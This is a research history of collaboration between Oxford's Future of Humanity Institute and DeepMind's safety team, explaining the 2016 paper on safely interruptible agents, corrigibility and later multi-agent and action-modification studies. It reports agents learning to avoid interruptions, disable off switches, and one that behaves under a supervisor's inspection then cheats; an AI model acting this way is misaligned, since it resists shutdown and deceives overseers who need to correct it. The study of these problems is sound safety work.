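# Research ties between the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind's safety team

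## The two institutions and the ideas they shared before 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the University of Oxford's philosophy faculty. From 2005 until it closed in April 2024, it studied long-term questions about humanity, especially risks to its survival. DeepMind, a London company, set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, and has belonged to Google since 2014. From 2016, researchers at the two institutions wrote papers together on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, under human control. The institutions also ran joint seminars and shared some staff. Before 2016, their ties were much weaker and consisted of a talk, a few conferences and visits, and shared ideas about how a powerful artificial agent would behave.

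### A philosophy institute turns to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. FHI received a small share of it, enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, puts Martin's initial grant and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. In the early years, this money paid for three researchers besides the director.

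Most of their work then was on the ethics of human enhancement, which the European Union funded. Members had worried about AI for years, but it became a core part of their research only around 2010, more or less by accident. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks (ways in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential), and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller that brought the subject to a wide public.

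Much of the book's case rests on two claims that FHI's researchers had worked out in papers of 2012 and 2013. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals benefit from many of the same intermediate steps. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure cancer are both more likely to succeed if they stay switched on and keep their present goals. Together, these claims imply that a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist people who try to fix it. The argument assumes only that the machine pursues its goal competently, not that it is malicious or conscious.

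FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Armstrong's post began in September 2011, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki chronology. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted whether AI safety had any real science in it, and that FHI's members began to publish at AI conferences partly to answer them. A theorem about a learning algorithm, presented at a conference that machine learning researchers already attended, was harder to dismiss than a chapter about superintelligence. This partly explains why a philosophy institute would want co-authors in industry.

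### DeepMind, and what Shane Legg had said

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, met the AI researcher Shane Legg at University College London in 2009. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to TIME, they aimed to develop AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems. (Most accounts date the founding to 2010, but a seminar notice, UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), gives 2011.) The same notice lists deep learning, reinforcement learning and systems neuroscience as the company's ingredients. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 (Royal Academy of Engineering, *Pioneer of artificial intelligence technology and challenging domains*). It was Google's largest European acquisition up to then, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2016), a University of Oxford notice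 for a lecture by Hassabis.

Legg spoke publicly about dangerous AI before DeepMind existed. On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London called "Machine Super Intelligence", which was also the title of Legg's doctoral thesis. The last of its 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. David Wood (2009) considered that slide the climax of the afternoon in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

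Legg gave his fullest early statement in answering Alexander Kruel, who began asking researchers a fixed set of questions in 2011 for LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. LessWrong is a web forum that grew out of a blog with roots at FHI. Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, if people built it badly, at perhaps 5% or perhaps 50%, and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but feared that wider alarm could start an arms race between companies or governments.

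So the concern was present at the top of DeepMind from the start, even if FHI later added to it. Legg and Bostrom also had overlapping social circles. The Birkbeck talk was at a meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group, and Bostrom had spent the 1990s among transhumanists, people who hope to radically improve human biology and lifespans. The scene was so small that it is hard to say who got which idea from whom.

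On method, though, Legg seemed to differ from FHI, whose work was then mostly abstract analysis. Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He said useful work was already possible on some theoretical questions, but abstract analysis of AGI's dangers would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of what an AGI would be.

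### Conferences and visits, 2011 to 2015

Hassabis spoke at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, when DeepMind was a few months old and little known. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* gives the dates as 14 to 17 January and the venues as St Catherine's and Jesus colleges. Sandberg describes the conference as FHI's first explicitly about AI and prints a photograph of Hassabis presenting. An early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among those attending, more than three years before publication, but it is unclear whether Hassabis read it. He does not seem to have been a main attraction. A forum thread, *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, reproduces part of the conference report, and the people named in that part are better known, such as the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and Moshe Looks of Google. Bostrom and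 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, spoke at the conference about steering towards safe AI.

FHI polled the participants. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, about 41% of those they could have had, and asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Legg answered nearly the same question for Kruel, and the two sets of answers make an odd ladder:

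| Chance of human-level AI | Median answer at the conference | Legg's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2018 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2150 | 2050 |

Legg put the chance of machine intelligence at 50% by the same year that the typical participant put it at 10%. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the poll was informal and its participants self-selected, but these people had given up a long weekend to discuss machine intelligence, and DeepMind's co-founder still expected it decades sooner than most of them did. Legg and the participants were closer on the consequences. Many respondents gave substantial probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and this uncertainty within individuals was greater than the division between optimists and pessimists.

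The next well-documented occasion is a conference on the future of AI, held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk. Bostrom spoke, and a sizable group from FHI attended. (Sandberg's caption to the group photograph mistakenly gives January 2016; the history's main text gives 2015.) The conference is weak evidence of contact with DeepMind in particular, since neither Sandberg nor Timelines records who came from the company. Its effect on FHI's budget is easier to trace, because that July the Future of Life Institute announced its first AI safety grants, including $1.5 million for Bostrom to set up a research centre on AI strategy. Ough also lists Hassabis as a visitor to FHI's offices by the middle of the decade.

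DeepMind's ties to FHI can be confused with the partnership it formed in October 2014 with Oxford's departments of Computer Science and Engineering Science. The company had hired the founders of two Oxford start-ups, Dark Blue Labs, which worked on getting computers to understand ordinary language, and Vision Factory, which worked on recognising objects in images. Two of the professors involved, Phil Blunsom and Nando de Freitas, split their time between the company and the university. Google made a seven-figure donation, shared by the two departments, and the plan included internships, lectures and workshops. This money was not what brought FHI and DeepMind's safety team together in 2016. The announcement mentions neither FHI nor safety, and Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income up to 2016 has 60% from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors, with no line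 for DeepMind.

### Reinforcement learning

Both institutions described agents in terms of reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It was DeepMind's main engineering method and a natural way to frame FHI's worries about machines that pursue goals.

At each step the *agent* (a program, say, that plays a video game) is in some *state* s, which describes its situation. It takes an *action* a. The environment returns a *reward* r, which is just a number, and a new state s′. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with a high total reward over time, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

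r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy. Most of the methods in this report use a more specific quantity, Q(s, a), which is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

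The difficulty is to learn Q from experience. Two standard rules do this, and they differ in a single term. After each step, both move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

**Q-learning:** Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

**Sarsa:** Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In Q-learning, the new estimate is the reward plus the value of the *best* action b available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa instead adds the reward to the value of the action a′ that the agent *actually takes* next. (The name stands for the data the rule needs, which are state, action, reward, state and action.) Researchers call Q-learning off-policy because it learns the value of the best behaviour whatever the agent does, and Sarsa on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent is following, mistakes included.

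A common textbook example of the difference is an agent walking along a cliff edge. Suppose a step along the edge has a reward of −1, the best move from the next square has an estimated value of 10, and stepping off the cliff has a value of −100. Because the agent explores, it steps off one time in ten. With no discounting, Q-learning leaves out these slips and values the step at −1 + 10 = 9. Sarsa includes them in its average and values the step at −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2. An agent trained with Q-learning therefore walks along the edge, which is the shortest route and the best one for an agent that never slips, while one trained with Sarsa learns to stay away from the edge. If exploration fades gradually enough, both rules eventually reach the same values, but their values differ while the slips continue.

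The learning algorithms Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently when a human operator sometimes takes over an agent's controls. Q-learning values each action as if nobody will interfere, while Sarsa includes the interference in its estimates, so a Sarsa agent can learn to avoid the places where people step in. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute made this contrast central to their 2016 paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

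### AIXI

To study safety questions about agents without the limits of real learning algorithms, theorists often use AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's thesis. AIXI starts with every computable environment, that is, every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. Then it takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward across all the remaining programs. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work through every possible program, some of which never halt. But its exact definition lets theorists prove things about an extremely capable agent instead of guessing,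 which partly addresses Legg's complaint about shaky abstractions.

### Corrigibility

The idea closest to the later joint work is corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, change or shutdown by its operators. The term entered the technical literature with *Corrigibility* (2015), which Armstrong wrote with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The paper's test case is a shutdown button. An agent that expects 10 units of value from its work and 0 from being off has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but if being off is worth 20, it has a reason to press the button itself.

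Armstrong had proposed a way between the two in *Utility Indifference*, an FHI report from 2010, the year before FHI hired him. The list *Future of Humanity Institute Technical Reports* describes it as a method for making an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world. Applied to the button, the method compensates the agent for exactly what it loses, 10 units here, so that both branches are worth the same and the agent gains nothing by influencing which one happens. Soares and colleagues found this insufficient because an indifferent agent, though it has no reason to prevent the press, also has no reason to keep the button working or to put one in any new machine it builds. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and they left even this small version of the problem open.

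## Safely Interruptible Agents: the joint paper of 2016

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treated the shutdown button as a problem about what an agent learns, whereas earlier work on corrigibility had focused on what an agent values. A robot's supervisor will now and then press a big red button to stop a harmful sequence of actions and put the robot somewhere safer. If the robot would have earned reward from that sequence, it loses reward with each press, and reinforcement learning favours behaviour that avoids such losses. After enough presses, the robot may learn to avoid the places where people stop it, or to disable the button.

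Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has written the correct reward function, and ask only how to keep interventions during training from distorting what the agent learns. This problem is much narrower than the one in *Superintelligence*, and engineers would recognise it, since anyone who trains a robot sometimes has to intervene by hand. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the example of a Mars rover that learns to drive on Earth. Its trainers shut it down and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds, but nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to expect these interventions.

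### The warehouse robot

"Safely Interruptible Agents" uses the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside for a reward of 0 and then carry a box in for a reward of 1. Carrying boxes in earns more because it matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to hurry out, shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot gets no reward for the trip.

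Without the interventions, a fetching job is worth 1 and a sorting job 0.6. With them, fetching pays 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.5, and sorting wins. The robot learns to stay indoors even though nobody has changed their mind about which job matters more. (The numbers work only per job. Going outside takes a time step of its own, so fetching earns just 0.5 per step even in dry weather, and a robot that maximised reward per step would stay in regardless.)

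Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, an obvious fix, creates a bias of its own. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short forum post, gives an example in which an agent chooses between two options. Leaving aside discounting, option b is worth 1/2. Option a sometimes leads to a good state worth 2/3 and sometimes to a bad one, and is worth 1/3 on average. People interrupt the agent whenever it reaches the bad state, and delete the episode. In the remaining episodes, option a always leads to the good state, so the agent values it at 2/3 and switches to it. The agent then reaches the bad state, and needs interrupting, more often than before.

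Armstrong's earlier idea of compensating the agent for what it loses was another candidate, but it dealt with the bias from only a single interruption, and a robot in training needs to be stopped repeatedly.

### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong leave the rewards and the training data alone and change the agent's behaviour instead. When the button goes down, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, and to the learning algorithm this looks as if the agent had picked those actions itself. An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

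- The *initiation function* I(h) takes the history h of everything the agent has done and observed, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. It might return 1 when a signal arrives from the operator's remote control, or when a sensor detects a cliff edge.
- The number θₜ, also between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent complies with such a call at time t.
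- The *interruption policy* π_INT is what the agent does while it complies, such as backing away from the edge or stopping all movement.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the policy it actually follows is a mixture of the two:

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

When the button is pressed (I(h) = 1) and θₜ = 0.9, for example, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten and otherwise carries on as before. θₜ is a setting inside the agent that gives the chance that a press has any effect, not the chance that somebody presses the button. The designers let some presses do nothing for reasons related to exploration.

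### What counts as safe

The definition of safe interruptibility is about the long run. Take the history that the agent has produced up to time t, interruptions included, and suppose that from this moment nobody ever interrupts it again. Compare what it would earn by following its ordinary policy π with what it would earn by following π*, the best possible policy for that environment:

gap(t) = V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ)

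The policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which this gap vanishes as t grows. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time, which allows occasional lapses. Both policies start from the same history because in many environments an agent can make mistakes it cannot undo, and comparing it with an agent that never made them would be useless.

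So the agent may learn from being stopped that a cliff exists, but it should end up acting as though no one will ever stop it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove with a two-state example that an agent can fail this test if it instead maximizes its reward given that interruptions will continue.

In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, always taking a is best and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If interruptions in state 2 succeed at least half the time, the value of always taking a drops below 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Always taking b in state 1 has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that maximises its actual reward, taking interruptions into account, therefore stays in state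 1, where it can't be interrupted, and remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum.

### Why the button must sometimes fail

θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, because learning algorithms of this kind reach the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Setting θ to 1 from the start would be the simplest design, but the button would then always work, which can prevent this exploration. If someone stopped the warehouse robot every time it stood in the rain, it could never learn the value of carrying a box in the rain. How fast θ may rise depends on how much exploring the agent has to do.

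For Q-learning and Sarsa the calculation is short. On its nth visit to a state, let the agent explore with probability c/√n, which means picking one of its m actions at random, and let it ignore a press with probability c′/√n. The constants c and c′ are positive and no larger than 1. Whatever the operator does, the chance that the agent tries a given action on that visit is at least

(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

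The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, the agent tries the action infinitely often. If the chance of ignoring a press fell as 1/n instead, the terms would fall as 1/n^1.5. Their sum is finite, so under constant interruption the agent could eventually stop trying certain actions altogether.

These schedules are slow. With c′ = 1, the agent still has a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit to a state, and a one in a hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. Under another schedule in the paper, where the chance of ignoring a press falls as 1/log t, it is still about 7% after a million time steps. A smaller c′ lowers these figures but also slows learning, and the button is still not certain to work at any finite time, which is a bad property in an emergency stop. A real machine would presumably also need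 a switch that cuts the power, and the theorems do not cover what an agent learns from that switch. Orseau and Armstrong list a faster rise in θ among their open questions.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and a one-term repair

Q-learning is already safely interruptible because its update doesn't depend on who chose the current action or who will choose the next one. An operator who repeatedly takes over changes which entries in the agent's table are updated, and how often, but not the values they converge to. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state while its exploration gradually fades, the policy it follows when not interrupted converges to the optimal one. The warehouse robot values going outside by the best action available there, which is carrying a box for a reward of 1, so the shutdowns don't affect its estimate.

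Sarsa is not safely interruptible because, during an interruption, its update uses the next action chosen by the interruption policy. This makes a trip outside worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot stays inside. In the two-state example, a Sarsa agent ends up staying in state 1 to avoid interruption.

The repair, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, changes where a single term comes from:

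Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with a′ drawn from π(· | s′)

The formula looks like ordinary Sarsa, but a′ is now an action that the agent's own policy, π, would have picked in the next state, whether or not the agent carries it out. Since π includes exploratory actions, a Safe Sarsa agent still keeps back from a cliff edge while it explores, but its value estimates no longer include the risk of being interrupted by the operator. In the long run it reaches the same values as Q-learning.

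Such a small change is enough, which fits a remark Armstrong (2016) made in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* while the joint paper was under review. After a table of methods for several kinds of agent, Armstrong wrote that the main insight was that "it's generally not too hard" to find a method that suits a given agent, rather than any particular method.

### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

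The results for Q-learning and Sarsa hold in environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other. FHI was concerned about far more capable agents in far more complex environments. AIXI would be the natural agent of this kind to test, but it does not explore enough. It can settle on a wrong model of its environment and never take the actions that would correct it, so it may act suboptimally even if nobody interrupts it.

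Orseau and Armstrong therefore took an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had designed in 2011 for all computable deterministic environments. Like AIXI, it cannot be built. It has a fixed list of every such environment, finds the first one that fits its observations so far, and follows the best policy for that one. From time to time it acts at random instead, in bursts whose length grows logarithmically with time.

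In the original design, the chance of starting a burst at time t is 1/t. With so little exploration, θₜ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), so after a million steps the agent would still ignore more than a third of presses. Orseau and Armstrong called this "unsatisfyingly slow". They raised the chance of a burst to the order of 1/√t, which allows θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), and proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

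The core of the proof is by contradiction. The agent moves down its list each time the evidence rules out an environment, but it can never move past the true one, so it eventually stops. Suppose it stops at a false environment and keeps losing more than some fixed amount of reward as a result. The false environment must then differ observably from the true one within some fixed number of steps, τ, if the agent takes the right sequence of actions. The bursts of random actions eventually become long enough to contain that sequence. Interruptions can disrupt a burst, but the chance of τ steps in a row without one is at least about (1/log t)^τ, which shrinks so slowly that the agent is certain to complete the sequence eventually. It then rules out the false environment and moves on, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped. The rest of the proof shows that the bursts are rare enough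 not to spoil the average.

Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counterexample to a concern of Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that intelligence alone need not produce resistance, but it doesn't refute the argument for an agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive. The two-state example a few pages earlier comes close to proving that argument for a simple case.

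### The "big red button" in the press

Orseau and Armstrong presented the paper in New York in June 2016, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a well-regarded machine learning venue. Pickles announced for the university, in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, that Oxford academics were "teaming up" with the company, though the paper had only one author from each side. Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research" and had no doubt that the two institutions would work together again.

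In its summer update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) counted over 100 media articles that mentioned the paper, and reported that Hassabis and Legg had both pinned tweets about it. That is a lot of attention for a paper whose main results concern the limits of Q-tables. The press took up the phrase "big red button" from the abstract. Business Insider used it in the headline *Google has developed a 'big red button'*, though the article explained that the aim was to keep agents from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) and Myers (2016), in *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*, used "kill switch", and Newsweek wrote of an off switch against rogue machines. Gizmodo noted that the paper was much less apocalyptic than this and kept to simple examples. The Machine Intelligence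 Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), with which Armstrong was also affiliated, called the coverage "often hyperbolic" in its newsletter. Orseau told the BBC that concern was sane but that nothing yet known required people to worry.

The sharpest complaint came from computer scientists at EPFL, a Swiss university, who were extending the result. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) called the red-button description misleading because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch. Companies have since begun to sell kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that lets an operator halt a single AI agent or a whole company account and block the credentials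 the agent needs.

### Indifference, not cooperation

Even for the learning problem, the theorem guarantees less than the headlines suggested. MIRI described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, which does not include helping the operators. Like the indifferent agents that Soares and colleagues had examined, a safely interruptible agent has no reason to break the button, but also no reason to repair it. Armstrong distinguished corrigibility, which concerns operators changing an agent's values, from interruptibility, which concerns them changing its policy.

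Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If operators switch a robot off for an hour every night at 2 am, they would want it to plan for the interruption and finish or secure its work beforehand. A safely interruptible robot would start a delicate job even at 1:59.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit, for an agent that never stops exploring. It doesn't cover the agent's behavior after a finite amount of training, when its estimates may still carry the bias. The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which excludes actions such as permanently destroying the button.

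Richard Möhn tested interruptions in practice on a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Möhn's program ended the episode whenever the cart went more than 1.0 units to the right. With these interruptions, the cart's average position moved left, from −0.06 to −0.12 with a variant of Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning. Möhn's earlier runs had given quite different numbers each time, and Möhn mostly listed questions instead of drawing conclusions. The shift under Q-learning would not contradict the theorem anyway, because the interruptions ended the episode, and with it any chance of further reward, instead of switching the agent to another policy. That made them part of the environment, and Q-learning ought to learn to avoid them. Whether an agent is safely interruptible therefore depends as much on how the interruption is implemented as on the algorithm.

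### Several agents at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail when several agents learn side by side. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Each car is rewarded for going fast and penalized slightly for getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, but when Bob's car is right behind he doesn't, for fear of a collision. Since braking slows both cars, Bob's car earns more reward by tailgating. When the road later turns snowy, Adam has good reason to brake but is afraid to. Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not help, because Bob's car learns from the interruptions to Adam's.

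With several learners, the definition also has no single optimal policy to refer to, because what is best for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replaced optimality with two requirements. The agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often, and the probability distribution of each update to an agent's Q-values, given the current values, the state and the action, must not depend on θ.

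Q-learning meets these conditions if every agent observes what all the others do and learns values for their combined actions. This soon takes too much computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially as agents are added. Agents that learn only about their own actions need less computation, but they fail to meet the conditions even in a trivial game where two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose operators repeatedly interrupt A to make it play 0 and B to make it play 1. If B's own estimates also favour 1, then B plays 0 only when it is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring. This has probability (1 − θ) × ε/2, where ε is B's rate of exploration, and it is also A's chance of a reward for playing 0. So A's estimate of the value of playing 0 depends on how often the operators interrupt B.

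El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending a signal to every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, so that all of them can discard that step. Deletion went wrong in the forum example because people deleted whole episodes according to where the agent had ended up, which removed the bad outcomes from the data. In the multi-agent case, an interruption at any step depends on the current situation and not on the outcome of that step, and the researchers prove that discarding such steps leaves the remaining outcomes undistorted.

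### When someone else changes the action

Orseau and Armstrong had been unsure about policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning values for actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, gave a more general account that covers some of these methods. Both worked at DeepMind, and Eric Langlois was also at the University of Toronto. Their model adds to ordinary reinforcement learning a rule that determines which action is actually taken, given the state and the agent's whole policy. Such a rule can represent an operator's interruption, a safety filter, a worn-out motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run.

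In this setting Q-learning ignores the changes, just as it ignores interruptions. Sarsa has two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* updates with the action that the agent's policy would pick, which is the idea behind Safe Sarsa, and it also ends up ignoring the changes. *Empirical Sarsa* updates with the action that really happens. It takes account of future changes but not of a change to its present action, and in some environments it has no stable solution. Evolution strategies, a policy-search method that tries out many variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward, take all the changes into account. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't explain why Sarsa and Q-learning can behave differently, as it had seemed to.

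Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task with a loophole. The agent first chooses between a simulation and the real world. In the simulation it earns 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the loophole, and in the real world 2 and 3. If it enters the real world, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, at a cost of 3. The table gives the policies that each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs. (The rewards leave out the one time in ten when the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose.)

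| Algorithm | Enters | In the simulation | In the real world | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real world | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real world | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real world | Behaves | Cheats | 3 |

An agent that did the task properly in both places would earn 2, but none of the algorithms learned to do this. Evolution strategies found something worse, a policy that behaves well under inspection and cheats afterwards, which Langlois and Everitt compare to the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here, even though they earn the least. These algorithms don't take oversight into account, so they can't learn to fool it, and the supervisor catches them every time and can see that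 the reward function has a flaw.

But an algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores other changes to its actions. Langlois and Everitt ran the algorithms on two small test environments that DeepMind had published in 2017. In one, the agent can disable its own off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An operator's override and the whisky can both replace the action the agent picks with a different one, and each algorithm either accounts for both or ignores both.

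Q-learning can learn to avoid the bottle if the designer records the move the agent picked while drunk instead of the one it made, because the stumbling then becomes part of how the environment responds. The operator's overrides can still be hidden from the agent. However, the designer must separate the two kinds of disturbance in advance, and the method works only for changes that depend on the action the agent picked, not for a supervisor who inspects its whole policy.

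## Seminars, shared posts and theory papers, 2016 to 2018

The interruptibility paper had one author from each institution, but by the end of 2016 more of their researchers were in regular contact. In its *Annual Review 2016*, the Future of Humanity Institute reported weekly meetings and monthly seminars with DeepMind on technical AI safety. These alternated between Oxford and London, and people from both sides gave updates on advances in the field.

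### The seminars

FHI gave the topics of only one seminar, the last one before it published the review in January 2017. There, Orseau outlined his work on agent models, and Owain Evans, an FHI research fellow, led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a recent proposal from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group. In that proposal, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to work it out from the person's behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong had set this problem aside in their own paper.

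It is unclear when the seminars began. Timelines dates FHI's web page about the collaboration to 22 September 2016 but gives no start date for them. They were still running the next spring, when the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) wrote that the two institutions "continue to co-host monthly seminars".

That autumn, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, was taking part in a seminar series with DeepMind and would present there the next quarter. Drexler wanted to reframe AI safety in terms of services. On this view, AI research is a collection of tasks that people can automate one at a time, so AI could speed up its own improvement without anyone building a single agent with goals of its own, which was the picture in *Superintelligence*.

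It is unknown whether Drexler gave the talk or when his seminars ended. The last clear sign of the seminars is from the third quarter of 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) mentioned neither the talk nor the seminars in its update for the last quarter of that year. This is weak evidence that the seminars had stopped, because the update was shorter than earlier ones and left out the notes on each researcher, where the seminars had appeared.

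Almost everything on record about these meetings comes from FHI, which had a reason to call the collaboration "fruitful" because it was also inviting donations in some of the same updates. The record from DeepMind's side is little more than Orseau's prediction, in June 2016, that the two institutions would work together again. No minutes or attendance lists are public. The meetings clearly took place, and fairly often, but outsiders can't tell how many people came or whether the meetings changed anyone's research.

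### Jan Leike and the research associates

The clearest case of a shared researcher is Jan Leike, who earned his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. FHI hired Leike in 2016, and he spoke as one of its researchers at a colloquium in Berkeley that began in late May. By the time FHI published its annual review on 25 January 2017, he had moved to DeepMind. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him years later for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, called the Oxford post a "brief postdoc". Leike's Wikipedia article says it lasted six months.

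Leike remained a research associate at FHI. In early 2017 MIRI also announced him as a research adviser, so he was affiliated with DeepMind, FHI and MIRI at once. He still held the FHI title in March 2018, when Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced him as a DeepMind research scientist in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He told Wiblin that he was on DeepMind's technical AI safety team and worked on how to make AGI safe.

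FHI's research associates varied widely in how involved they were. Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor at Yale, helped organise FHI's strategy team and took a sabbatical year to work with it. The economist Robin Hanson published a book about a future populated by emulated human minds, and FHI helped organise a workshop and a public talk about it. FHI counted associates among its roughly 24 people in 2016 and reported their papers alongside those of its own staff. Its reports from 2016 and 2017 do not mention pay or fixed duties for associates.

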